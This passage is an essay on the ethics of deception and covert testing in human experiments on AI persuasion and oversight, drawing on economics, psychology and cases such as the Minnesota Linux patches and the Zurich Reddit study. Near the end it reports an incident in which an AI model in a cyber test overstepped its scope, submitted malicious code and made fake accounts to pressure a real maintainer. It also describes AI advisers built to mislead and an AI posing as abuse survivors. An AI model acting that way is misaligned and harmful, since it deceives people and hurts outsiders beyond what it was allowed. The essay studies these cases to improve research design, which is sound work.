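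Some companies have set up their own ethics review. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* describes nine Google DeepMind experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers gave an AI model a covert goal, such as making one option in a health or financial decision look better. They told it to use manipulative tactics in one condition and not to deceive people or invent misinformation in another. The company's Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee, an internal board chaired by independent academics, supervised the work. The researchers thought it indefensible to cause real harm, so they looked for small changes in belief and behaviour. At the end, participants watched a video, read an explanation and took a compulsory quiz on it.

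That debriefing is more thorough than the federal rules require. The weakness of company review is that the company chooses the committee's members and powers. A Common Rule board must have at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution, and members may not review projects in which they have a conflicting interest. An independent chair provides some of the same protection. To judge how much, outsiders would need to know whether the committee can stop a study the company wants and whether it ever has.

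University review does not guarantee scrutiny either. The board that declined to review the study by Liu and colleagues said it was not human subjects research. That decision is hard to reconcile with the Common Rule, which counts a living person as a human subject if a researcher obtains information about them through an intervention or interaction and then uses or analyses it. Measuring how far manipulated arguments move people's verdicts seems to fit that definition. Perhaps the board thought the study was about the debates and not the judges, but the judges' mistakes are the main result of an adversarial judge experiment.

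Readers therefore learn little from a bare statement that a board approved or exempted a study. Published studies could add a short appendix with more useful details: the reason for any exemption, whether the board allowed changes to consent, and the exact words that judges read before they agreed.

### Whether deceived participants mind

The British Psychological Society's *Code of Human Research Ethics* treats deception as inappropriate if participants are likely to object, or to be uncomfortable or angry, when they learn about it. The American rules have no such test. A board that applies the British test has to predict participants' reactions, and psychologists disagree about what those reactions usually are.

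Allan Kimmel, Arndt Bröder and James Korn defended deception in 1998, in reply to criticism from Hertwig and Ortmann. Their best argument is that some important behaviour cannot be studied without it. Researchers cannot wait for real emergencies, so they stage epileptic seizures to see who helps. People who know a study is about giving in to social pressure will try not to give in. If participants do not mind being fooled, as Kimmel believed, a ban would sacrifice this knowledge to protect people who see no need for protection.

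Some evidence supports Kimmel. In some studies that Hertwig and Ortmann review, participants in deceptive experiments said they enjoyed them more and learned more from them than participants in honest experiments did. That may be partly because staged emergencies are more exciting than memory tests. Students also tend to be less critical of deception than ethics committee members are, which suggests that boards may overestimate how much participants object.

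Other studies found the opposite. In one from 1983, only the deceived participants rated the experiment as worthless, were annoyed by it and would not recommend it to a friend. In a 1987 experiment, people judged the length of lines while others gave false answers. Those who had been deceived were more depressed, hostile and anxious than those who had not, but they were no less willing to take part in future research, so asking only about willingness would have missed their distress.

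Larry Christensen reviewed this evidence in 1988 and concluded that participants "do not seem to mind being misled". He left out his own earlier finding that people who had knowingly been through a manipulative experiment tried to resist manipulation in later ones.

Hertwig and Ortmann conclude that it is still unclear whether deception makes participants resentful, and suggest that the answer depends on the kind of deception and its severity. Most of the studies are decades old, and none of the experiments described here involved an AI adviser. The most useful finding for the example study, from research on negotiation, is that people who expect lies may not react badly to them. If that applies to judges, telling them about the adviser beforehand should prevent much of the resentment.

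Whether participants resent being deceived does not settle whether deceiving them is ethical. Baumrind objected partly because deception violates trust and people's right to decide for themselves, and a researcher can violate both without making anyone angry. Though a strict critic, she did not demand that researchers reveal everything. She thought it a worthy aim to disclose whatever could affect a person's decision to participate, but conceded that incomplete disclosure is not intentional deception. On this view, researchers may withhold their hypothesis, but they may not describe a lying adviser as reliable.

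Critics also argue that deception can spoil the data it is meant to protect, because participants who suspect it may behave differently. Kimmel wrote that the effects of suspicion "appear to be negligible", but Hertwig and Ortmann found evidence of larger effects in 14 conformity studies that compared suspicious participants with unsuspicious ones. Suspicious participants conformed less in ten of the studies and more in none, and most of the differences were medium to large. This does not prove that suspicion caused the difference, since independent-minded people may be both more suspicious and less likely to conform.

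Experiments in which researchers created the suspicion themselves are better evidence. In the eight that Hertwig and Ortmann found, general warnings that a study might involve deception mostly made no difference, but participants often behaved differently when they received a specific tip-off or knew for certain that the researchers would deceive them.

Participants can also become suspicious without being warned about deception. During a mock jury experiment in the 1980s, one of the six jurors had a real epileptic seizure. Three of the other five later said they had wondered whether it was staged, and two looked for hidden observers while they helped. The only juror who helped promptly had never taken a psychology course. If the researchers had been studying altruism, they might have mistaken the others' suspicion for indifference.

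The same thing could happen with a cover story about a reliable adviser. Suppose trusting judges go wrong in 60% of misleading sessions, but a third of the judges see through the story and go wrong in only 30%. The researchers would measure an error rate of 50% and report it as the rate for trusting people. They would have lied to all 300 judges without learning how trusting people behave. They can ask judges afterwards whether they were suspicious, but some who were will not admit it.

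Judges who discover the lie may also distrust the next study they join, even if its researchers are telling the truth. Kelman feared this in 1967, and it is the main reason experimental economists went further than psychologists and effectively banned deception.

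## Experimental economics' rule against deception

Experimental economists infer what people want from the choices they make for money, which is possible only if participants believe the instructions. Sidney Siegel, a psychologist and statistician, feared that students no longer believed them. He wrote that students knew of so many experimental hoaxes that they might doubt a researcher's promise to pay them. From the 1970s, the economists Vernon Smith and Charles Plott turned this worry into the no-deception rule, a convention that researchers do not lie to participants.

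Gneezy quotes the economist David Cooper, who asked Plott and other researchers how the rule began. According to Cooper, it grew gradually out of Plott's and Smith's early papers. They feared losing control over what participants believed, and they also had to persuade economic theorists that their experiments were cleaner than psychologists' experiments. Gneezy hopes that economists no longer need to prove this.

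Journals enforce the rule by rejecting papers. *Experimental Economics*, the field's leading journal, does not consider studies that deceive participants. Individual reviewers are less consistent. *Experimental Economics' Inconsistent Ban on Deception* (Hersch, 2015) cites a survey in which 60% of respondents had reviewed a paper they considered deceptive. A third of these reviewers said they would always recommend rejecting such a paper, about half would treat the deception as a major weakness, and 15% said it would make little difference. Economists also accept audit studies, in which researchers look for discrimination by sending people to pose as car buyers or job applicants. The people posing as buyers lie to sales staff and waste their time.

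Two of the three reasons for the rule concern whether an experiment's results can be trusted. These reasons apply to judge experiments in any field, including those run by AI safety researchers who could ignore the rule because they don't plan to publish in an economics journal.

### Three reasons for the rule

The first reason is moral. Smith wrote that he had really adopted the rule because deception "is immoral". Gneezy imagines a researcher who promises participants $10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the researcher announces tails without tossing the coin, the participants have been cheated. Announcing heads without a toss and paying everyone costs them nothing, but it is still a lie. *The Online Laboratory* (2010), a guide to running experiments on the internet, warns that deception in experiments played for money could amount to fraud.

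Another reason for the rule is that researchers can't interpret choices without knowing what participants believed. Hersch illustrates this with two games about dividing $10. In the dictator game, one person decides how much to give a stranger, who has to accept it. In the ultimatum game, the stranger can refuse the offer, and then neither gets anything. In one experiment, 21% of people gave half in the dictator game, while 75% offered at least half in the ultimatum game. The difference suggests that fairness alone does not explain the generous offers, unless people in the dictator game suspected that the stranger did not exist. In that case, their keeping the money would be weak evidence of how much they care about fairness.

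Third, a researcher who lies may cause this problem for other researchers. Laboratories often share a pool of participants, and people who discover a lie in one study may doubt the instructions in the next. Tim Cason, a former editor of *Experimental Economics*, joked that the journal might publish a deceptive paper but would reject any later paper from the same laboratory.

Such doubt could change the results of a judge experiment, as the earlier confidence calculation shows. In that calculation, a judge who believed that the adviser was right 90% of the time ended up 92% confident after a convincing argument. If another laboratory had lied to this judge last month, the judge might discount the stated 90% to 70%. The same argument would then raise the odds that the adviser is right from 7:3 to 28:9, leaving the judge only 76% confident.

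This judge would still follow the adviser, since even an unconvincing argument would leave them 54% confident in the adviser's answer. Their doubt would lower their confidence without changing their verdicts. If they discounted the figure to 60%, an unconvincing argument would leave them at 43%, and they would reject the answer. Their error rate in misleading sessions would then fall from 100% to 60%. Researchers who assumed that the judge believed the instructions would attribute this drop to skill at spotting weak arguments.

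### Evidence that deception contaminates the pool

Jamison, Karlan and Schechter (2008), in *To deceive or not to deceive*, tested the third reason by deceiving some people and inviting them back. They recruited 261 people at the University of California, Berkeley, to play a game in which one player could send money to a partner. The researchers tripled whatever the first player sent, and the partner chose how much to return. In the control group, 132 people played with each other. The other 129 thought they were also playing with each other, but they were playing against a computer, and the researchers told them so at the end.

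Two to three weeks later, a different researcher invited everyone to a new study, with an extra $10 for coming. The 142 people who returned played the dictator game with $20, chose between pairs of gambles, and played a game in which they could cooperate with a partner or betray them. The riskier gamble gradually became more attractive, so anyone who switched back and forth was probably not taking the task seriously.

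| | Not deceived | Deceived |
|---|---|---|
| Returned for the second study | 58% | 51% |
| Women who returned | 66% | 43% |
| Men who returned | 48% | 65% |
| Average amount kept in the dictator game | $14.58 | $14.92 |
| Betrayed their partner | 65% | 68% |
| Chose inconsistently between gambles | 3% | 14% |

Gneezy says the experiment showed that significantly fewer deceived people came back, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. Only the drop among women remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of return rates they compared. Nine of 65 people gambled inconsistently in one group, compared with 2 of 77 in the other. After a similar correction, the only evidence of a difference was weak and came from the women. Jamison and colleagues concluded that their results gave the rule "qualified support".

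The change in who returned could still matter. Women made up 65% of the returning control group but 52% of the returning deceived group, so a later researcher would have studied a different mix of people without knowing why.

In *The Costs of Deception*, Ortmann and Hertwig (2002) found similarly mixed evidence in older psychological research. In one survey of 255 students, being deceived once was enough to make people expect more deception. In another study, participants who learned that the researchers had deceived them expected to be more suspicious in future, but did not think psychologists in general were less trustworthy. Telling participants about the deception afterwards, as ethics codes require, can therefore cause the suspicion that economists fear.

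Ortmann and Hertwig reviewed studies of how people behave in experiments after being deceived in an earlier one. Deception changed later behaviour in some studies but not in others, and more often when the new experiment resembled the old one. They found little evidence that merely hearing about deception affects people. They thought psychologists might have avoided the problem by recruiting people new to experiments. In a survey of 242 American psychology departments with participant pools, 93% recruited from introductory courses. Economists use more experienced participants, so deception might harm their research more.

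More recent experiments have mostly found no contamination. In *Much Ado About Deception*, Barrera and Simpson (2012) found that neither experiencing deception nor hearing about it significantly affected the validity of later results. Krasnow, Howard and Eisenbruch recruited more than 600 people from psychology, economics and online participant pools. According to the Psychonomic Society, people who had experienced deception were no more suspicious than others, and suspicious people divided money much as trusting people did. The data favoured the hypothesis that suspicion had no effect over the hypothesis that it had some effect by more than 30 to 1.

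In *Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior*, Rahwan, Fasolo and Hauser (2022) ran two experiments with 927 and 1,209 online workers. Participants flipped a coin or rolled a die in private and were paid according to the result they reported, so they could cheat. The researchers told some participants the true purpose of the study and others a false one. In the second experiment, they told one group that the study was about "Juggling Clowns" to make them suspicious. That group was more suspicious, but no more or less honest than the others. People who had experienced deception in earlier studies were also more suspicious, but no less honest.

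These results are good evidence that mild deception does not ruin later experiments on honesty or generosity, but much weaker evidence about judge experiments. A worker who distrusts the researchers can still report a die roll honestly, but a judge has to decide whether to believe an adviser the researchers provided, so distrust of the researchers can easily become distrust of the adviser. Rahwan and colleagues also found that previously deceived workers were 13 percentage points more likely to remember the study's stated purpose. More attentive and suspicious people may well be harder to fool. The closest older evidence is from the conformity experiments, where suspicious participants often gave in less to other people's wrong answers.

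### What suspicion does to an error rate

Suppose judges in the example study read, truthfully, that half of the advisers defend the wrong answer, but 30 of the 300 judges don't believe this and think the true figure is 70%. Even a convincing argument then leaves those 30 only 36% confident in the adviser, so they always reject the answer it defends. This makes them right in every misleading session and wrong in every honest one.

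If the other 270 judges believe the instructions and reason as in the earlier calculation, they err in 60% of misleading sessions and 20% of honest ones. Including the 30 suspicious judges lowers the overall error rate to 54% in misleading sessions and raises it to 28% in honest ones. Anyone who saw only the rate for misleading sessions would conclude that people are harder to fool than they are. In most experiments suspicion may or may not affect the result, but here it directly lowers the error rate in misleading sessions, which matters most for safety.

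Removing suspicious judges afterwards is unreliable. In two experiments that Ortmann and Hertwig describe, a confederate told participants about the study, and between about 30% and 80% of them later denied having had any information. *Assessing the Adequacy of Postexperimental Inquiries in Deception Research* (Blackhart, Brown and colleagues, 2012) also found that participants often hide their suspicions, and that offering a reward and asking the questions on a computer made them only modestly more forthcoming. Researchers should still ask judges about their suspicions, but the error rate in honest sessions is a better warning sign because judges cannot hide their verdicts.

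Even when researchers are honest with judges, their experiment could affect later ones. A judge who has spent an hour with lying advisers may be warier of the next AI assistant a researcher offers them. But they haven't learned to doubt researchers' instructions, so if the next study uses only honest advisers, its researchers can say so and have a good chance of being believed.

### Which omissions economists accept

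The rule is clear about lies but less clear about omissions. Gneezy discusses a survey of experimental economists by Gary Charness, Anya Samek and Jeroen van de Ven. About half of those contacted took part, 788 in all, and 445 students who had signed up for experiments at three universities completed a companion survey. Both groups rated seven practices from 1 to 7, first for how deceptive they were and then for how appropriate they would be if the research question was important and there was no other good way to answer it.

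| Practice | Deceptive: economists | Deceptive: students | Appropriate: economists | Appropriate: students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using people's answers in ways they don't know about | 3.2 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Promising random partners but drawing them from a subgroup | 3.2 | 2.9 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Not telling people they are in an experiment | 3.2 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Quoting other participants' average choice from an unrepresentative sample | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 5.1 |
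| Adding rounds after the announced end | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Relying on people to misread the instructions | 4.8 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| Using actors or computers that follow a secret script | 5.3 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 5.3 |

Economists were fairly tolerant of the first five practices but not of the last two, which are most like using a lying adviser without telling the judges. A designer who tells judges that advisers "can be mistaken", hoping they will imagine an honest adviser, is relying on them to misread the instructions. An adviser with secret orders to defend a wrong answer is very close to a scripted actor. A study with either omission would risk rejection by an economics journal, even if every sentence in its instructions were true.

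Students thought deception was much less unethical than economists did, rating it 2.8 on average against 4.7. Three-quarters said that learning of a deception would not make them take part in experiments less often. Only 27% of the students knew that their own laboratory prohibited deception, which is a problem for defenders of the rule because it can't do much to make participants trust instructions if they have never heard of it.

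Hersch argues that economists are inconsistent to tolerate misleading omissions while banning lies. In one published experiment, researchers added up the numbers that participants gave as answers to trivia questions. The people with the highest totals received a gold star, a ribbon and a round of applause. A high total had nothing to do with getting the answers right, but the experiment depended on participants assuming that it did. A participant who found out would have as much reason to doubt the next researcher as one who had been told an outright lie. Hersch concludes that if harm to the participant pool justifies a ban on lying, it also justifies a ban on this sort of trick.

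A defender of current practice could reply that economists have to draw the line somewhere, and that this line may allow plenty of useful research while preventing most of the harm. Hersch doubts that the best place to draw it is between lies and omissions. A better defence is that reviewers can easily check whether a sentence in the instructions is false, but can only guess what participants inferred from it. The charge does not apply to Ortmann and Hertwig, who want researchers to avoid violating participants' natural assumptions, whether by lying or by omission. They suggest using pilot sessions to find out what those assumptions are. In the example study, the researchers could show the instructions to 20 people and ask what they think the adviser is trying to do.

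### Weighing costs and benefits

Gneezy wants traditional laboratories to keep a strict ban on deception, but thinks online researchers should weigh the harms of deception against its benefits and follow a "no-lying norm". Under this norm, they could not tell participants anything false, but could sometimes mislead them in other ways. His main reason is that online participants already encounter deception in studies from other fields and cannot tell which researchers follow which rules.

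Prolific, a company that recruits people for online research, allows deception if researchers meet its ethical requirements. One example on its help page, *Can I run studies that deceive participants?*, is telling participants that they are interacting with another person when they are really interacting with an AI. In the second experiment by Rahwan and colleagues, only 11% of workers said they had never experienced deception in a study.

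*The Online Laboratory* drew the opposite conclusion in 2010. Online participants know almost nothing about a researcher except a username, so an honest researcher has little chance to build a reputation, and everyone depends on the reputation of the whole market. Widespread deception since then has weakened this argument, because one more lie does less damage when participants already expect to be lied to, but it still does some. Among the few workers in Rahwan and colleagues' experiment who had never experienced deception, 31% expected that being deceived would make them trust researchers less.

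A flat ban also avoids a problem with case-by-case decisions. The researcher who deceives gets the publication, while most of the harm falls on other researchers, whose participants become suspicious. Ortmann and Hertwig think this is why psychologists deceive people so often, even though psychology's ethics code treats deception as a last resort. They add that researchers who are allowed to deceive have less reason to invent honest methods.

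Gneezy's approach would change little in the example study. His no-lying norm would still forbid describing a lying adviser as a tool already checked for accuracy. It might allow the true but misleading statement that the adviser has read the whole story. But the researchers can run an honest version for some extra money, so even under a cost-benefit test they have little reason to mislead anyone about the adviser.

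### How the example study can follow the rule

The simplest way to comply is for the researchers to tell participants the truth and let only the adviser mislead them. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) says the rule prohibits paying participants differently from what the researchers announced and giving them false feedback. The instructions might read: "You will earn £2 for each right answer. In each session, a coin flip decides whether your adviser defends the right answer or the wrong one. The adviser may lie to you, but we will not."

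Each of these sentences has to be true. Giving every judge exactly two misleading sessions would be fairer, but then a coin flip would not decide each session, and the researchers would have to describe the real procedure. A judge who was sure about the first three sessions could then work out the fourth.

Paying for accuracy gives judges a reason to think carefully, but misled judges earn less. At the error rates in the earlier calculation, a judge with four misleading sessions would earn an average bonus of £3.20, while one with four honest sessions would earn £6.40. In the experiment by Jamison and colleagues, deceived people seemed less likely to return if they had also been unlucky with their pay, perhaps because they suspected that the researchers had rigged the pay too. The instructions should therefore explain that luck affects the bonus. Secretly topping up the unlucky judges' bonuses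 would be kind, but it would break the announced payment rule.

The adviser should lie only about the question. If it told a judge that disagreeing would cost them their bonus, the judge might reasonably think the threat came from the researchers. The researchers can put their own instructions on a separate page and tell judges not to rely on anything the adviser says about the study or about judges' pay. They should also forbid the adviser to discuss either subject, because judges may forget the warning.

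Honest instructions make it harder to study people who trust their adviser. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) describes an experiment that economists would not accept. Participants thought they were testing how useful a cybersecurity chatbot was. It gave them good advice on three tasks, then the researchers secretly replaced it with one trained to give bad advice on the last two. Afterwards, the researchers explained the deception, taught participants the correct advice and asked them to sign the real consent form. Anyone who refused could have their data deleted and still receive full pay.

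In the survey by Charness and colleagues, 28 researchers suggested replacing scripted actors with a method from economics. Using this method, the economist Nicholas Bardsley told participants that some of the situations they would face were fictitious, without telling them which, and that only the real one would affect their pay. Participants who wanted to earn as much as possible therefore had to treat every situation as real.

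The example study could use the same method. The researchers would tell judges that the adviser is right 90% of the time in one real session, that this may be false in three fictitious sessions, and that only the real session counts towards their pay. A judge who wants to maximise their pay should trust the adviser equally in all four. With 300 judges, the study would have 900 fictitious sessions, and the researchers could assign a wrong answer in 600 of them. The straightforward honest version at 90% needs 1,500 judges to produce 600 wrong answers.

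The method depends on judges understanding the payment rule and caring about it. Some may enjoy catching a liar more than earning £2, and others may find it hard to trust an adviser after reading that its description could be false. The researchers could check for this by giving another group a single real session with no mention of fictitious ones. If that group trusts the adviser much more, the method has not reproduced ordinary trust.

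## Covert tests of reviewers who never agreed

Judges who sign a consent form know they are in an experiment. The designer of the example study could avoid this by testing people at their ordinary work. For example, companies that train AI systems pay people to rate answers, and researchers could slip misleading answers into the raters' queue without telling them. The raters would not be on guard, so their error rate would reflect their normal behavior. Researchers have run covert tests on journal referees, volunteer programmers and members of an online forum, and in each case people objected when they found out.

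### Fabricated papers for social work journals

William Epstein, a social work researcher, tested whether journals favour studies that report success. As he describes in *Confirmational Response Bias Among Social Work Journals* (1990), he made up a study of asthmatic children who spent time away from their parents and sent it to 146 journals in social work and related fields. In one version the separation helped the children, and in the other it did not. Both versions used the same method, so a fair referee should have treated them alike.

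The journals' decisions suggested a bias towards the successful version, but Epstein considered this finding tentative. He was more confident that few of the social work journals' referees wrote knowledgeable or objective reviews, and he thought the best reviews came from journals in other fields. An editor complained to the National Association of Social Workers, which considered disciplining Epstein for the deception.

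Epstein had better reasons for secrecy than most. Comparing real papers would not have shown whether journals favor papers that report success, because those papers may also be better. If Epstein had asked for permission, the most careless journals would have had the most reason to refuse. Editors also have power over other people's careers, so outsiders have a legitimate interest in how they use it.

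But much of the burden fell on referees, who are normally unpaid. If 100 of the journals had each sent the paper to two referees, and each referee had spent three hours on it, the experiment would have taken 600 hours of their time.

### Flawed patches for Linux

Linux is free software that runs most web servers and, as part of Android, most phones. Anyone can propose a change to its core, the kernel, by sending a patch to the maintainers, who review it before accepting it. In 2020, two researchers at the University of Minnesota, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, sent maintainers a handful of patches under false names. The patches appeared to fix small bugs but were designed to introduce security flaws. The researchers planned to reveal the flaws before any of the patches became part of Linux.

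The university's ethics board decided that this was not research on human subjects, even though the experiment tested whether particular people would notice a trick. Another board later made the same decision about the study by Liu and colleagues.

In April 2021, a member of the same research group submitted more faulty patches. The researchers said these were honest mistakes, but the maintainers suspected another experiment. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, banned the entire university from contributing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. Developers then had to check the university's earlier work, which HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum* says included nearly 400 bug fixes since 2018. They found that none of the deliberately flawed code had reached the main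 version of Linux, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*.

The researchers withdrew their paper, which a leading security conference had accepted. The Linux Foundation, which supports Linux, demanded that the university's future ethics reviews normally ensure that people being experimented on have consented, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University*. The University of Minnesota's computer science department apologised for the "extra work" and called the research project "inappropriately designed" in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021).

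Researchers learned little from the experiment, despite the trouble it caused. A handful of patches is far too few to estimate how often maintainers miss a flaw. Even if maintainers had caught five out of five, their true miss rate could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level.

### AI comments on r/changemyview

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their mind, they award it a "delta". Over about four months between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted 1,783 AI-written comments there. According to The Decoder, they tried a generic AI, one trained on the forum's style, and one that tailored its arguments to the person it was answering. The tailored version earned deltas 18% of the time and the generic one 17%, compared with about 3% for human commenters.

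The comments earned 137 deltas in total, a rate of about 8%. This is lower than the rate reported for any of the three versions, so the researchers must have calculated those rates from a smaller set of comments or in some other way. Many of the forum's topics also have no agreed right answer, so a delta doesn't count as an error, and the experiment couldn't show whether the AI made people's beliefs less accurate.

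The AI often made false claims about itself. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes comments in which it posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. The researchers had another model guess users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts so that the AI could tailor its arguments. They falsely told this model that the users had given informed consent.

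The university's ethics commission had called the study "exceptionally challenging" in advance, according to a university spokesperson quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers*. The commission had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, but this advice was not legally binding. The researchers informed neither the users nor the moderators until they had finished collecting data, and they broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments.

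After the moderators complained, the commission told them that the lead researcher had received a formal warning. It also said that suppressing publication would be disproportionate because the project yielded important insights and risks such as trauma were minimal. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes this response. The researchers later decided not to publish, although a draft had already circulated. Reddit announced that it would make formal legal demands, and the commission said it intended to review such projects more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

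The commission may have been right that few individuals suffered serious harm, but its quoted reasoning does not address harm to the forum. Sara Gilbert, research director of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose without that trust. The researchers also could not have explained the experiment to everyone it affected, because anyone can read a Reddit discussion without leaving a trace. Some people probably read an invented story about abuse and never learned that it was false.

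### Why organisations accept simulated phishing

Many employers covertly test their staff. In simulated phishing, an employer sends employees a harmless imitation of the emails criminals use to steal passwords, and records who clicks the link. Those who click usually see a short lesson. Employees do not agree to receive the individual email, but most organisations consider this ordinary security training.

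A simulated phishing test differs from the Linux experiment in several ways. Employers often announce that they run such tests and keep only the timing and content secret. Employees deal with the emails during paid working hours, and the lesson may help them recognise real attacks. The organisation whose staff time is used also chose to run the test, whereas nobody with authority over Linux had agreed to the flawed patches. A click on a harmless link damages nothing outside the organisation.

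Employees can still object to the content of a test. In December 2020, the web company GoDaddy sent staff a fake email promising a $650 holiday bonus, then told those who had responded that they had failed a test. The company apologised after the story became public. It could have tested whether staff click on suspicious links by using an email that did not raise their hopes about money during a pandemic.

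Announced phishing tests are a useful model for the example study. An AI company could tell its raters that it will occasionally insert misleading answers and explain how it will use the results. It should also promise not to punish anyone for being fooled, because employees may find it hard to refuse a test their employer proposes. A company that disciplined raters for mistakes would be using the research to monitor its staff, and raters might start rejecting anything that looked doubtful.

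### The case for secrecy

The best argument for covert testing is that people behave differently when they know about the test. The Minnesota researchers explained in their apology that maintainers who had been asked for permission would have looked out for the flawed patches. The Zurich researchers wrote that disclosing the AI would have made their study unfeasible. Both teams have a point, since warning people about a specific conversation does change how they respond to manipulation.

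Covert tests can also reveal weaknesses that are hard to measure openly. For *Social Phishing* (2007), Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues sent fake emails to students at Indiana University. The university's ethics board had allowed them to do this without getting the students' consent first. When the email appeared to come from a friend, 72% of students entered their university password on the linked website, compared with 16% when it came from a stranger. Students who had just agreed to a study of fake emails would probably have checked more carefully, so the researchers might have underestimated how dangerous a familiar name is.

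But this argument only shows that a covert test may give a more realistic number. Researchers still have to show that the number justifies the burden on other people, and that they cannot get it with consent.

One harm is lost time. If each of the 600 misleading sessions in the example study took 20 minutes, a covert version would take 200 hours from people who had other work to do. Volunteers have the least time to spare. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), written by a volunteer maintainer of the plotting software matplotlib, describes how a surge of low-quality contributions produced with coding agents makes it hard for maintainers to keep up with reviews. Researchers who add fake submissions make it harder for volunteers to find the useful ones.

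Covert tests also make people more distrustful, as Kelman warned about deceptive studies in general. Some readers of the Retraction Watch article replied that trust in anonymous commenters was misplaced anyway. A little more caution might protect people from real attackers, but it also makes them suspicious of honest contributors, such as a student whose clumsy patch now looks like sabotage.

People in a covert test also have no chance to refuse. This matters little if the test is a harmless email about a parcel, but a great deal if a survivor of sexual abuse is replying to a machine that has invented a similar past. According to The Decoder, the Zurich researchers apparently knew that the moderators would have said no. Researchers who expect a refusal should change the study and still ask for consent. Review boards can waive consent under limited conditions, but they should not treat an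 expected refusal as proof that asking is impracticable.

Epstein's study is the hardest case for this view, because a journal might refuse to be tested in order to hide poor reviewing. A covert test may be defensible if the public has a strong interest in an institution's conduct, and the test takes little time and involves nothing personal. Volunteer programmers and AI companies' raters do not have the power of such an institution, and researchers will need their goodwill for later studies.

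Researchers can often study persuasion with consent instead. The moderators of r/changemyview told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them beforehand, and pointed to studies the forum had already taken part in. They also said that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. That method avoids deceiving members, but it cannot show how an unsuspecting member would respond to a new argument. Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments show that researchers can also study persuasion on a large scale without using other people's forums.

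When a test depends on surprise, people can agree to it months before it happens. In *Influence of Patients' Requests for Direct-to-Consumer Advertised Antidepressants* (2005), Kravitz, Epstein and colleagues sent actors posing as patients to 152 American doctors. The doctors had agreed to see two such actors but did not know when they would come. They suspected an actor in only a small minority of visits, so the researchers could still observe fairly ordinary behaviour.

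The Minnesota researchers could have done something similar. Suppose 20 software projects each review 1,000 patches over six months, and their maintainers agree to let 10 of each project's patches be fake. Each patch then has a 1% chance of being fake, which gives a busy maintainer little reason to read it differently. One trusted person in each project knows which patches are fake and stops them before release. With 200 fake patches in total, the researchers could estimate the error rate with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points or less, far more precisely than with a handful. Maintainers might be unusually careful in the first few weeks, so the researchers could wait before sending any fake patches.

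This design still takes time, and maintainers who agree may be more diligent than those who refuse. But a modest bias is easier to accept than a ban, a withdrawn paper and months of suspicion. Designers of most judge experiments should therefore prefer advance agreement to secrecy.

### When a test reaches outsiders by accident

An experiment can involve people without their consent even if the researchers never meant to test them. In July 2026, UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic AI model, to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the institute had deliberately enabled internet access, as was then standard in its cyber tests, and that the safeguards Anthropic uses for generally released models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the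 test that affected real people and organisations.

In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. The institute had reported in its *Incident Report* in August that the maintainer refused the code. The institute had also worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the model had left behind and notify the users it had contacted.

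The institute had planned to test a model and involved this human maintainer by accident. The maintainer's experience was still much like the Minnesota experiment, with the added pressure of invented supporters.

The researchers could not rely on the model to leave outsiders alone. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, giving invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own replays, the model stopped only 5% of the time even after researchers added evidence that the people were real.

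The institute admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It now requires researchers to justify such access and is introducing monitoring that can block actions during a test. The example study needs the internet less than a cyber test does. Its adviser can argue about a detective story using only a chat window, so the researchers should give it no way to contact anyone else.

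### Questions about people outside the study

A consent form covers only the person who signs it. Before approving a judge experiment, a reviewer should also ask about everyone else it could reach:

- Who else might see the misleading arguments? A judge who is allowed to do research might repeat a false medical claim on a public forum or ask a relative about it.
- Can the adviser send messages, post online or change anything outside the experiment? If so, what technical barrier limits it, and who can stop it immediately?
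- Whose unpaid time will the study use? If the researchers need referees, moderators or maintainers, have those people agreed to the extra work?
- What happens if somebody believes the false material and acts on it? Someone has to be able to stop a flawed patch before release, or a fabricated paper before publication.
- Have the researchers asked the people who run the community or workplace? If they expect a refusal, what would they have to change to get permission?
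- If the researchers change the tactics halfway through, who will review the change? The moderators of r/changemyview complained that the Zurich team had begun tailoring arguments to individuals without a further ethics review.
- How will the researchers find and inform outsiders if something goes wrong? If they cannot identify the people who might be affected, they should keep the material out of public places.

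## Choosing the questions and limiting the attacker

Even with proper consent, some questions are unsuitable because of what judges might do if they believed a false answer.

Designers can't simply pick the safest questions, because those are usually the least like the ones people would face when supervising advanced AI.

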